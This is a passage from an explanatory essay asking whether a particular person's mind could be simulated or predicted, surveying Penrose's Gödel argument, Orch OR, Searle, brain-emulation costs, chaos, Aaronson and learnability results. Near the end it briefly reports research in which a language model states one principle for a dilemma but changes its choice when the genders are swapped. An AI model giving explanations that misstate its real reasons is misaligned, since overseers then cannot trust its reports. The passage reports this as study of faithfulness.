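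This answers Chalmers's claim that such confidence is always contradictory, but it doesn't show that mathematicians are entitled to that confidence. If the mathematician is F, then "F never proves a contradiction" is itself a statement that a computation never stops, namely a search through F's proofs for a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem implies that F can't prove this statement if F is consistent. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine can therefore reject step 2 and keep the supposition in step 1.

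Penrose finds that hard to accept. He writes that the whole point of a proof is to produce belief, and that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But a mathematician can trust every proof she has checked without being certain that her methods will never lead her into error, just as an author may believe each sentence in her book and still expect it to contain a mistake.

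Real mathematicians do make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed it was wrong for eleven years. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he is talking about what they can see in principle. Putnam objects that Gödel's theorem does not apply to a program simulating someone who changes her mind about what she has proved. He adds that what an *ideal* mathematician would accept is a question about norms, and that if a computer program cannot capture a norm, this is no problem for physics.

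This objection is especially strong in Ruth's case, because simulating her means copying a brain that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. Penrose even allows that it may seem "not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be computational while the ideal they aim at is not. He then asks how they could get so close to that ideal. He considers it far-fetched that natural selection produced an algorithm that could handle advanced set theory, which was no use to our ancestors. He suggests that it favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. That is plausible, but selection could equally have favoured a general capacity for learning and reasoning that is computational.

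For any finite record, including everything Ruth will ever say, there is an ordinary program that reproduces it, but this is a poor objection to Lucas and Penrose. Penrose points out that the same is true of astronomers' observations of the planets, and that someone who stores correct answers in a list must already have a way of finding them. Nobody could tell which program was Ruth's until she had said everything in it.

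### Why quantum effects would not be enough

If the Gödel argument worked, physics would have to contain something that no computation can reproduce. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide it. Even if Ruth's brain were a quantum computer, a Turing machine could compute anything it could, and a simulation could imitate any random outcomes by choosing at random with the same odds.

Penrose therefore looks for new physics in the collapse of quantum states. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which combines several possible states, yet a measurement always finds just one. Physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose proposes that gravity is responsible. When a mass is in a superposition of two positions, each position goes with a slightly different shape of spacetime, and he thinks such a combination is unstable. It lasts for a time of roughly

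τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where E_G measures the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For the state to collapse after a fortieth of a second, E_G would have to be about 4 × 10^−33 joules. The more mass is displaced, the sooner the collapse.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move material around. He recalls reading Penrose's earlier book, *The Emperor's New Mind*, and deciding that microtubules could be the quantum computer Penrose needed. The two men called their theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), they describe conscious events as the ends of quantum computations in microtubules, when the superposition collapses in the way Penrose proposed.

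Non-computability is a separate part of the theory. Penrose explains that it would lie in *which* of the possible states nature selects, not in *when* the state collapses. A single selection might change the strength of connections among thousands of nerve cells at once. Hameroff (1998) describes the result as neither fully determined nor random, but influenced by a non-computable factor in spacetime.

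So evidence for quantum effects in the brain would not be enough to refute premise 3. The collapse would also have to follow Penrose's gravitational rule, the selection of its outcome would have to be non-computable, and that selection would have to affect what nerve cells do. Penrose concedes that his reasons for expecting a non-computable collapse are "admittedly far from conclusive". He mentions a very similar proposal by other physicists in which the selection is purely random. If they are right, a computer with a source of random numbers could reproduce the probabilities of the outcomes, even if microtubules were as important as Hameroff believes.

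### Can superpositions last in a warm brain?

When surrounding molecules collide with a system in superposition, they carry away information about its state, and the superposition soon stops having any observable effect. This is called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that in the brain it would take about 10^−20 seconds for a superposition of a nerve cell firing and not firing, and about 10^−13 seconds for one in a microtubule. Nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second or longer to do anything, so even the microtubule would lose its superposition ten billion times too quickly.

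Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled their theory, because he had assumed a much wider separation between the superposed states. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. This is far longer than Tegmark's estimate, but still at least 250 times shorter than the fortieth of a second their theory needs. They suggested that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules might protect the superposition for long enough. The dispute is therefore partly about whether living cells provide that protection, which calculation alone can't settle.

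The biophysicist Stanley Klein raised a different problem in his comments on Penrose's book. Penrose accepts that nerve cells fire classically, without quantum effects, so Klein asked how a superposition could get from one cell to the next. Penrose calls this a fundamental problem for the theory. Klein also complained that Penrose had never identified a change in the connections between nerve cells that quantum physics could cause but ordinary chemistry could not.

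Experiments have not filled these gaps. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. But such a drug can affect nerve cells through ordinary chemistry, and the researchers did not measure a superposition, let alone a non-computable one. Closer to Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff’s Orchestrated Objective Reduction* also notes that the theory lacks direct experimental confirmation.

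Without the Gödel argument, there is little reason to expect non-computable physics in the brain. Penrose disagrees because he thinks quantum theory needs a revolution in any case. He may be right about that, but a better account of collapse could still be computable.

### Is the mind too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion without appealing to new physics. They say that the mind belongs to a class of complex systems that nobody can model adequately in mathematics, and that a computer can't run a mind because it can run only what somebody has expressed mathematically.

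They contrast such systems with simpler ones like the planets orbiting the sun, which stay the same kind of thing and whose behaviour is mostly explained by one force. In a living organism, new kinds of parts appear and old ones change, different parts affect one another in different ways, and a constant flow of energy keeps the whole from settling down. Such systems are also non-ergodic, which means that however long we watch one, its past behaviour need not be representative of what it can do, so a statistical model fitted to the past may fail without warning.

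A simulation doesn't need a single formula for the behaviour of the whole system, although part of this argument relies on that requirement. There is no simple general formula for the future positions of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, but a computer can still follow them by working out the forces at one moment, moving each body a little, and repeating. Brain emulation would work in the same way. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the changing voltage across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. An emulation would combine many local rules of this kind, without anyone having to write an equation for the whole animal or person.

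Landgrebe and Smith can still rely on their objection that nobody has the right rules or the starting state for a whole brain. But that difficulty is one of measurement and biology, and it doesn't show that the rules can't be written.

Their point about unrepresentative data is a more serious problem for behavioural models. Ruth has never had a daughter leave home before. If her daughter's departure changes what she wants from a job, ten years of her messages may be a poor guide to what she will want next year. But an observer can learn from other parents whose daughters have left home. Weather is chaotic too, and the sun constantly drives it, yet forecasts for tomorrow are useful. The observer has to predict Ruth better than she predicts herself, and she has no adequate mathematical model of herself either.

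### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Chalmers separates three questions that Penrose tends to treat as one: what it takes to simulate what a person physically does, what it takes to produce consciousness, and what it takes to explain it. John Searle, for example, held roughly that computation is enough for the first but not for the other two.

In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside push Chinese characters under the door. He looks them up in an English rulebook, which is a computer program written out for a human to follow, and pushes other characters back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, and still doesn't understand Chinese. He argued that running a program therefore isn't enough for understanding.

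A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two sets of thoughts, only one of which he could report in English. Describing the room in more detail can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether following the right rules *is* understanding.

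Searle also argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer model of consciousness to be conscious than to expect a model of a rainstorm in London to leave anybody wet. The comparison works only if minds are like storms in this respect. By contrast, a simulation of an adding machine really does add, and a simulated chess player can win a real game. Simulated thinking would likewise be real thinking if thinking consists in processing information, but not if it depends on what the brain's chemistry does.

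Searle held the second view, which he called biological naturalism. He did not believe in souls. He said that we are machines, and that people might one day build another conscious machine by duplicating whatever in brains causes consciousness.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a version that gives life a larger role. The same program can run on different computers, but Seth argues that brains can't be cleanly divided into software and hardware, because a nerve cell's activity also changes the cell. He thinks that conscious experience arises from the brain's work in predicting and regulating the body to keep it alive. A computer that simulates this regulation has no metabolism of its own to maintain. Seth therefore considers conscious computers unlikely, though he doesn't claim to prove them impossible. The hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown which features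 of living things consciousness requires, or that it requires any that a computer lacks.

Penrose's theory does not avoid this difficulty. Chalmers observes that if it is mysterious why a computation should produce an inner life, it is just as mysterious why a quantum process in a microtubule should.

If Searle and Seth are right, an emulation of Ruth would have no experiences, just as a weather model produces no rain. But a weather model can still forecast rain, and the emulation could still give the correct odds that Ruth resigns by June. Searle assumes as much in his own example, where the answers from the room are as good as a Chinese speaker's. People could understand the emulation's answers even if it didn't, and premise 5 depends on how accurate those answers are. As before, the lack of experience would matter only for knowing how Sunday evening feels to Ruth.

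Even if consciousness helps to cause what people do, Searle's argument doesn't imply that a simulation without it would eventually get Ruth's behaviour wrong. A weather model contains no wind, but it predicts which trees will fall by computing the wind's effects. The simulation would fail for lack of consciousness only if consciousness affected behaviour in ways that no computation can reproduce. We would need evidence of the kind Penrose has been looking for to show that.

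## Could one particular person's mind be copied or reconstructed?

Premise 4 requires a simulation of Ruth in particular, built either from her brain or from the record of what she has said and done. If premise 3 is true and a computer can simulate brains, somebody could simulate a human mind without knowing anything about Ruth. They might assemble a typical brain from averages over many people. It might talk sensibly about pensions, but it would lack Ruth's knowledge that her daughter has exams.

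### From a brain to a running copy

To copy a brain, a laboratory has to preserve the tissue, image it, trace the wiring, work out how each cell and connection behaves, run the result on a computer and check it against the original. The wiring runs through synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and a complete map of it is a connectome. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed this work for five species. Their figures for four of them are:

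| | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped | Single cells recorded at once | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About 5,000, plus 600 electrical junctions | The whole nervous system, in several worms | About half | 136 neurons that steer a simulated body towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Over 50 million | One female's brain; one male's brain and nerve cord | Those in roughly the upper third of the brain | Nearly the whole brain, with simplified cells |
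| Mouse | About 70 million | About 500 million per cubic millimetre of cortex | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with one probe, during surgery | 86 billion simplified cells, without anybody's actual wiring |

Preserving a brain means filling it with chemicals that lock its structure in place. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity, gave a prize for a preserved pig's brain whose synapses were still visible under an electron microscope, so the method may well work at human scale. But the process kills the person, and the laboratory then cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick to image the synapses. No existing scanner can image synapses throughout a living brain. If Ruth's employer copied her by preserving her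 brain, she would not be alive to know herself better or worse than the copy's owner knew her. Premise 5 requires her to be alive, so premise 4 requires either a scanner that nobody has invented or a copy made from something other than her brain.

Imaging is slow but predictable. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running continuously, would take about four years to image a mouse's brain. At that rate, they would need about 9,500 years to image Ruth's. The raw images of her brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, while an estimate for 2025 put all the world's digital storage at around 16. Storage is an easier problem than imaging time, because compression has already shrunk such images 128-fold without spoiling the later steps.

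Tracing costs more than imaging. Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, but it makes mistakes that people have to find and fix. Checking just the local branches of one mouse neuron can take 40 hours. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that a whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues put the proofreading at upwards of $1 billion, so these figures are very uncertain. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping Ruth's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Better software could reduce that a great deal. The latest programs make at most a tenth as many of the worst errors as earlier ones.

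Checking a copy of one particular person poses a special problem. Researchers who study worms can pool neural recordings from hundreds of them, because one worm is much like another. A copy of a person has to be right where that person differs from other people, so the recordings have to come from that person, before the scan. Even in animals, recordings and a wiring map from the same individual are exceptionally rare. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

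### Why the worm's wiring doesn't fix its behaviour

Researchers published a wiring diagram of the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does.

A bare wiring diagram doesn't show whether a connection between nerve cells excites or inhibits. If two cells excite each other, activity in one can keep both going. If they inhibit each other, whichever is active silences the other, and the pair works like a switch. The diagram has the same two arrows in both cases. With thousands of connections, the same diagram is compatible with an enormous number of different nervous systems. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists other things that a count of synapses leaves out, including how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and how each cell responds to its inputs.

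Some of these could be measured in a worm, but biologists have direct electrical recordings from only a few kinds of its cells. The BAAIWorm team therefore adjusted the synapses in their 136-neuron model, listed in the table, until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. Many different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the model's settings are the same as a real worm's.

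The worm's cells also communicate outside the wiring. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to other cells and change how those cells behave. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently than the wiring suggested, partly because of neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them. For this reason, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for mapping molecules as well as wiring, starting with the worm.

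Worms also don't all share one wiring diagram that could be copied. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, although their cells mostly touch in the same places. Biologists don't yet know how much of this variation affects a worm's behaviour.

Another approach is to learn the patterns of neural activity directly, without mapping the wiring. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks' predictions held up for at most 20 seconds. By the researchers' own scaling figures, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The method depends on worms being nearly interchangeable, so it couldn't be used in the same way to copy one particular person like Ruth.

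### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, seemed to have gone further than the worm researchers. According to Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, one of the company's founders posted a video of a simulated fly, and a couple of days later its chief executive appeared to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) describes future human uploads that would keep a person's values, memories and relationships.

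The brain model was based on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. They chose that constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would drive the motor neuron that extends its mouthpart. Then they stimulated or silenced other cells in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right, which is striking for a model with a single adjustable number. But most of the tests concerned two circuits that biologists already understood well, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The model also has no electrical junctions, and its neurons are silent unless stimulated. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, which calls these results encouraging.

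Eon's addition was to connect this brain to a virtual body. The critics in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control that body, since the simulation seemed to lack the nerve cord that does the job of a spinal cord. They also complained that Eon had mostly combined existing models. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

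A video of a simulated fly walking realistically doesn't show that the brain behind it resembles a fly's, because enough training can get a lifelike walk out of almost any flexible network. *The digital sphinx* demonstrated this with a satirical experiment that gave a simulated fly's body the brain of a worm and trained the combination by trial and error until it moved convincingly.

The missing nerve cord has since become available. In September 2026 hobbyists started using a new map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that they had it playing the video game Doom. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of one, in which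 a fly plays a rhythm game, said that it could play only the one song it had learned.

Even a complete success with flies would be only limited evidence that Ruth's mind could be copied. Fly brains are wired in much the same way, and that wiring determines much of what they do. For instance, a physical ring of neurons serves as the fly's compass. Mineault points out that learning shapes a mammal's cortex far more. A copy of Ruth would be meant mostly to reproduce what she has learned. Even genetically identical flies have individual quirks, such as a lasting preference for turning left or right. But the fly whose brain supplied the map was dead, so Shiu's team tested its predictions on other flies and could not check whether the model reproduced that fly's quirks.

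### How much computing power a brain needs

Published estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^25, mainly because nobody knows how much detail matters. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the operations per second needed to simulate a human brain in real time:

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Cells that add up their inputs and fire | 10^18 |
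| Electrical activity along each branch of each cell | 10^22 |
| Amounts of proteins in each part of the cell | 10^26 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Zanichelli and colleagues give lower estimates for simple models, between 0.3 million and 4 million operations per second for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, simulating Ruth's 86 billion would take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers manage roughly 10^18, so they are fast enough for this level of detail. Memory and the time it takes to move signals between processors are bigger obstacles. When a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-sized cerebellum on nearly 83,000 linked processors, the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time.

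Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match what a human brain can do. A machine could match Ruth's skill at accounts by working quite differently from her brain, so his figure is not an estimate of the computing power needed for an emulation, though people sometimes quote it as one.

Teams have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. One had 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. No map of a human brain's synapses exists, so its builders had to infer the connections from much coarser data. They showed that a computer can run a network of this size, but the network did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

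### Chaos

Suppose all these difficulties are solved, and a computer starts running an excellent copy of Ruth's brain at noon on Monday. The copy still contains small errors. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the ordinary variation in the system:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after a time t, and λ measures how fast errors grow. If the copy is useful until its error reaches some limit Δ, we can solve for the time that takes:

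t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The time t for which the copy stays accurate depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so better measurements help very little. Measuring everything a thousand times more finely increases t by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every tenth of a second, λ is about 6.9 per second, and a thousandfold improvement in every measurement keeps the copy accurate for one more second. An extra minute would require sixty such improvements in succession, and long before then the laboratory would reach the jostling of molecules, below which there is nothing stable to measure.

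Nobody has measured λ for a human brain, but some evidence suggests that it is large for the details. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues made single neurons in rats' brains fire one extra time. They estimated that each extra spike caused about 28 more in the cells that the neuron connects to. If disturbances spread like that, two copies of a brain that differ by one spike will soon fire in quite different patterns.

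London's team also concluded that the cortex probably relies mostly on average rates of firing, because if one stray spike can disturb so many others, a brain that relied on the exact timing of each one could hardly function. This makes chaos less of a problem for the copy. Ruth's spikes on Monday afternoon may be unpredictable while her opinion of her manager stays the same. Some things about her are also self-correcting. When she loses her place in a column of figures, she goes back and finds it, and an accurate copy would do the same. Chaos matters most when a small difference can change the outcome, such as when the phone rings while she is deciding whether to send an email.

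Weather forecasters limit the errors caused by chaos by measuring the atmosphere again every few hours and correcting their models. A destructive scan can't be repeated, so it provides only one starting point. Even without chaos, the copy would diverge from Ruth because it would lack new information, such as what her manager says to her on Tuesday, unless somebody added it. An observer could supply some of this from her messages and calendar, but that would mean relying on behavioural data again.

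### Noise and quantum chance

Chaos doesn't require randomness, but the brain has randomness too. Synapses in the cortex often fail to pass on a signal, and whether a particular signal gets through depends on the movements of a small number of molecules. The channels that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane also open and close at random. Some of this randomness may be quantum, which no measurement could predict even in principle, and the rest comes from heat. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, because nobody can track the molecules in either case.

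If the simulation uses random numbers to imitate this noise, the copy will behave as Ruth typically would, but it may not do what she actually does. In a hundred runs starting from Monday noon, the copy might resign by June in seventy, but it would give her daughter's name correctly in all of them. The simulation's owner learns a great deal about Ruth's settled traits and habits from these runs, as well as the odds for her close decisions. But Ruth will decide whether to resign only once, and when she makes up her mind, she will know her choice, while the owner will still have only the odds.

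### Aaronson's argument from the no-cloning theorem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that it might be impossible to know even the probabilities of what a person will do. His argument, in the 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, starts from a theorem that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies a particle in state 0 correctly, producing two particles in state 0, and does the same for state 1. Quantum theory is linear, so what the machine does to a superposition follows from what it does to each part. Given a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, it must therefore produce

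a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are the same only if a or b is zero, in which case the particle wasn't in a superposition. Measuring the particle first doesn't help, because a measurement gives only one outcome and disturbs the state.

Aaronson then asks whether anything in a brain depends on such states. A quantum event might determine whether a single channel in a membrane opens, and chaos might amplify the effect until it changes whether a cell fires, and eventually what a person does. If so, nobody could learn everything relevant about Ruth without disturbing her, or make a second Ruth while keeping the first. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to another place, but it destroys the original. He also speculates that some of these states have survived undisturbed since the early universe and that we couldn't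 assign proper probabilities to them, in which case the copy's seventy runs in a hundred would not give the true odds.

Aaronson considers it an open possibility that a simulation of a person would work if it started in exactly the right state, but that nobody could find out what that state is. He says that whether this is true depends on facts about the brain. Unlike Penrose, he doesn't assume that the brain is a quantum computer or that physics is uncomputable.

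The usual reply is that the mind may not depend on the brain's quantum details. Laptop chips obey quantum mechanics too, yet we can copy files perfectly because each stored digit depends on the combined behaviour of many electrons, not on the exact state of any one. If memories and habits are stored in the strengths of synapses and the kinds of molecules there, they can be copied in the same way. Some medical evidence supports this. During certain heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain shows no electrical activity, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities intact. That would be surprising if memory and personality depended on delicate quantum states.

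Aaronson can accept all this and still say that quantum events tip some close decisions. But to show that the copy's odds are wrong, he would also have to show that those events differ from ordinary noise in a way that affects what people do, and no experiment has found such a difference. The theorem rules out a perfect duplicate of Ruth but allows a copy good enough to have her memories and her doubts about the job.

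### Turing's wager

The other way to reconstruct Ruth is from what she says and does. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

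A diary, or even a record of everything a person ever says, contains too little information to recover her exact brain. If Ruth speaks 16,000 words a day for sixty years and each word carries ten bits of information, her words come to roughly 3.5 billion bits. Her brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, specifying them all would take nearly thirty thousand times as much information as her words contain. Her words might still be enough to predict her, since much of what her synapses do is probably common to everyone or makes no difference to the questions we want to ask.

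Turing thought we might fail to discover the causes of behaviour by observing it, even with enough information. In 1950 he answered the objection that humans can't be machines because no set of rules governs everything they do. He replied that such laws could exist without our finding them, even after a thousand years of watching. As evidence, he cited his small Manchester program, which gave unpredictable sixteen-figure replies. Later writers call this argument Turing's wager.

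Suppose the program's 1,000 units of storage were single binary digits. There would be 2^1000 possible programs, or about 10^301. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so about twenty replies could be enough to rule out all the programs but one. But nobody could find that program by checking them in turn, because there are far more of them than atoms in the universe. Modern encryption relies on the same gap between having enough information and being able to work out what it implies.

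Ruth, however, differs from Turing's program, which he designed to be unpredictable. Other people have to be able to predict her if she is to hold a job or keep a friend. The wager is also about finding the complete rules, and a behavioural model can be useful without them. The wager does show that a large amount of data doesn't guarantee success by itself. Working out from Ruth's choices what she *wants* is harder than predicting them.

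### Is it intractable to learn human behaviour from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to have proved that finding a program that behaves like a human by learning from data is intractable. This is a stronger claim than Turing's wager. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so such a program could exist, but they argue that the time required to find it grows so fast with the complexity of the situations it must handle that no realistic computer could do it.

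The argument assumes favourable conditions for the engineer. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it, and she may use any learning method. She has to find a program, no larger than a given size, whose behaviour in new situations is human-like noticeably more often than random choice would be. "Noticeably" is a very low bar here, since the advantage over chance may shrink as situations get more complex, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

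The proof connects her task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be hard:

1. Somebody provides examples labelled yes or no, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which.
2. Hirahara showed that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods, using random choices, for a whole class of famously difficult problems called NP. Almost no computer scientist believes such methods exist.
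3. Suppose the engineer has a fast way to learn human-like behaviour from any set of examples. Give it the labelled examples as though they were situations and behaviours.
4. If a short program gets every label right, her method will find one that beats chance. If no short program does, it can't.
5. Test the result on new examples. Whether it beats chance solves the problem in step 1, so her method can't exist unless almost everyone is wrong about NP.

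Most critics object to step 3, because the labelled examples needn't resemble human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* possible pattern of behaviour, but not that the patterns people actually produce are among the hard ones. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a reply the same year. He added that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like", and would have to account for the fact that real learning systems are built in ways that make some kinds of pattern much easier to learn than others.

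Ruth's own industry provides a comparison. Finding the best way to pack cargo of different sizes is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast method that finds the best packing for every possible load. Shipping firms still pack containers every day, because they don't face every possible load and don't need the best packing.

Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases. That is fair, and it makes their theorem a good answer to anyone who says that enough data must *inevitably* produce a human-like mind. Settling for a rough imitation doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because the theorem covers any program that does even slightly better than chance across the whole range of situations. But if human behaviour were as hard as the hardest cases, nobody could learn to predict it better than chance, and AI systems already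 do that on many questions about named people.

Neither the theorem nor Turing's wager rules out a more useful kind of approximate model, one that gives up generality. Such a model might answer only a few kinds of question, such as whether an employee will leave within six months. It can rely on simple regularities, like the habit of rewriting a CV and never sending it, and it can infer things about Ruth from data on thousands of people who resemble her. It will be least reliable where Ruth differs from those people.

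## What would an AI with a perfect simulation of a person know?

Suppose that premises 1 to 4 are true, and that an AI has obtained, without harming Ruth, a simulation of her that is perfect in Deutsch's sense, so it gives the correct odds for everything she might say or do. The obvious way to use the copy is to ask it about her. It would answer with the same mistakes Ruth makes about herself, because a copy that corrected them would not be perfect. If Ruth is wrongly sure that she will resign by June, the copy is too. It misunderstands her pension in the same ways. It gives the same explanation she would for wanting to leave, even if she has talked herself into a false one.

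An AI that only asks the copy questions therefore learns nothing that Ruth couldn't have told it. Watching the copy's nerve cells fire doesn't automatically help either. According to the post in The New Atlantis, Newton would not necessarily have discovered his laws by making a perfect simulation of a falling apple. He would still have had to explain why the simulated apple fell.

### Running the same evening a thousand times

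But the AI can run the copy through the same moment many times, change one circumstance and compare the results, and read the copy's internal states. Ruth can't do any of these things with herself.

Ruth lives through each evening only once, so if she turns down a job, she never finds out whether she would have done so nine times in ten or only five. The owner can restart the copy from the same instant as often as it likes. Each run starts without memory of the others, so the copy can't get bored or try to be consistent, as Ruth might if asked the same question twice. If the true chance that she accepts is p, the share of acceptances in n runs will typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/n). When that chance is seven in ten, the typical error is about 5 percentage points with a hundred runs and about half a point with ten thousand.

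Changing a circumstance is more informative, because it can show what causes a choice. Suppose Ruth says that pay decides which jobs she takes. The owner sends the copy a job offer in 2,000 runs, always starting at the same moment. In 1,000 of them it varies the pay and keeps the commute at 40 minutes. In the other 1,000 it varies the commute and keeps the pay at £40,000. The results might look like this:

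| What the owner varies | Offer | Acceptances in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | £38,000 | 205 (41%) |
| Pay | £42,000 | 220 (44%) |
| Commute | 20 minutes | 365 (73%) |
| Commute | 60 minutes | 90 (18%) |

The extra £4,000 raises acceptances by 3 percentage points. Chance typically produces a difference of about that size between two sets of 500 runs, so pay may have no effect here. The shorter commute raises acceptances by 55 points, about twenty times what chance would typically produce. For offers like these, Ruth is wrong about what decides her choices, and the owner now knows something about her that she doesn't.

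The owner still has to interpret its findings carefully. An extra £20,000 might matter a great deal. Ruth might also have meant that she ignores any job below £35,000, and every offer in the test was above that. The runs also don't show why the commute matters. Perhaps she wants to be home when her daughter gets back from school. The owner could test this with more runs in which the daughter has already moved out, but it would have to think of that first, and Ruth may already know the reason.

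Researchers already run experiments like this on language models, which are programs that write text piece by piece by calculating with billions of stored numbers, called parameters. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then changed the prompts to find its cause. One model, Gemma, had to explain a short piece of code that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 runs it gave the range as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had been causing it. An investigation like this costs a dollar or two.

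The same method can show when a model misstates its own principles. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a vehicle that will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and explained that when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

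### Reading the copy's internal states

Looking for the commute among the copy's internal states wouldn't necessarily be quicker. Those states are just unlabeled numbers, perhaps a voltage for every stretch of every nerve cell. To read them, the owner needs a theory of which patterns amount to wanting, fearing or remembering something. It could record the copy while the copy talks about what it wants, and look for patterns that go with the words, but this would teach the owner to detect what Ruth would *say* she wants, including her mistake about pay. It could instead look for patterns that go with the choices she makes, but then it would need the runs first.

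Language models show how hard it is to understand a system even with complete access to it. Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy it exactly, start it from the same text as often as they like and inspect every number it computes. In principle they can also switch off the randomness in its choice of words and repeat a run exactly. No neuroscientist has this kind of access to a brain. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, says that we still do not understand how these systems work. People design the training procedure, but they don't choose what the model learns from it.

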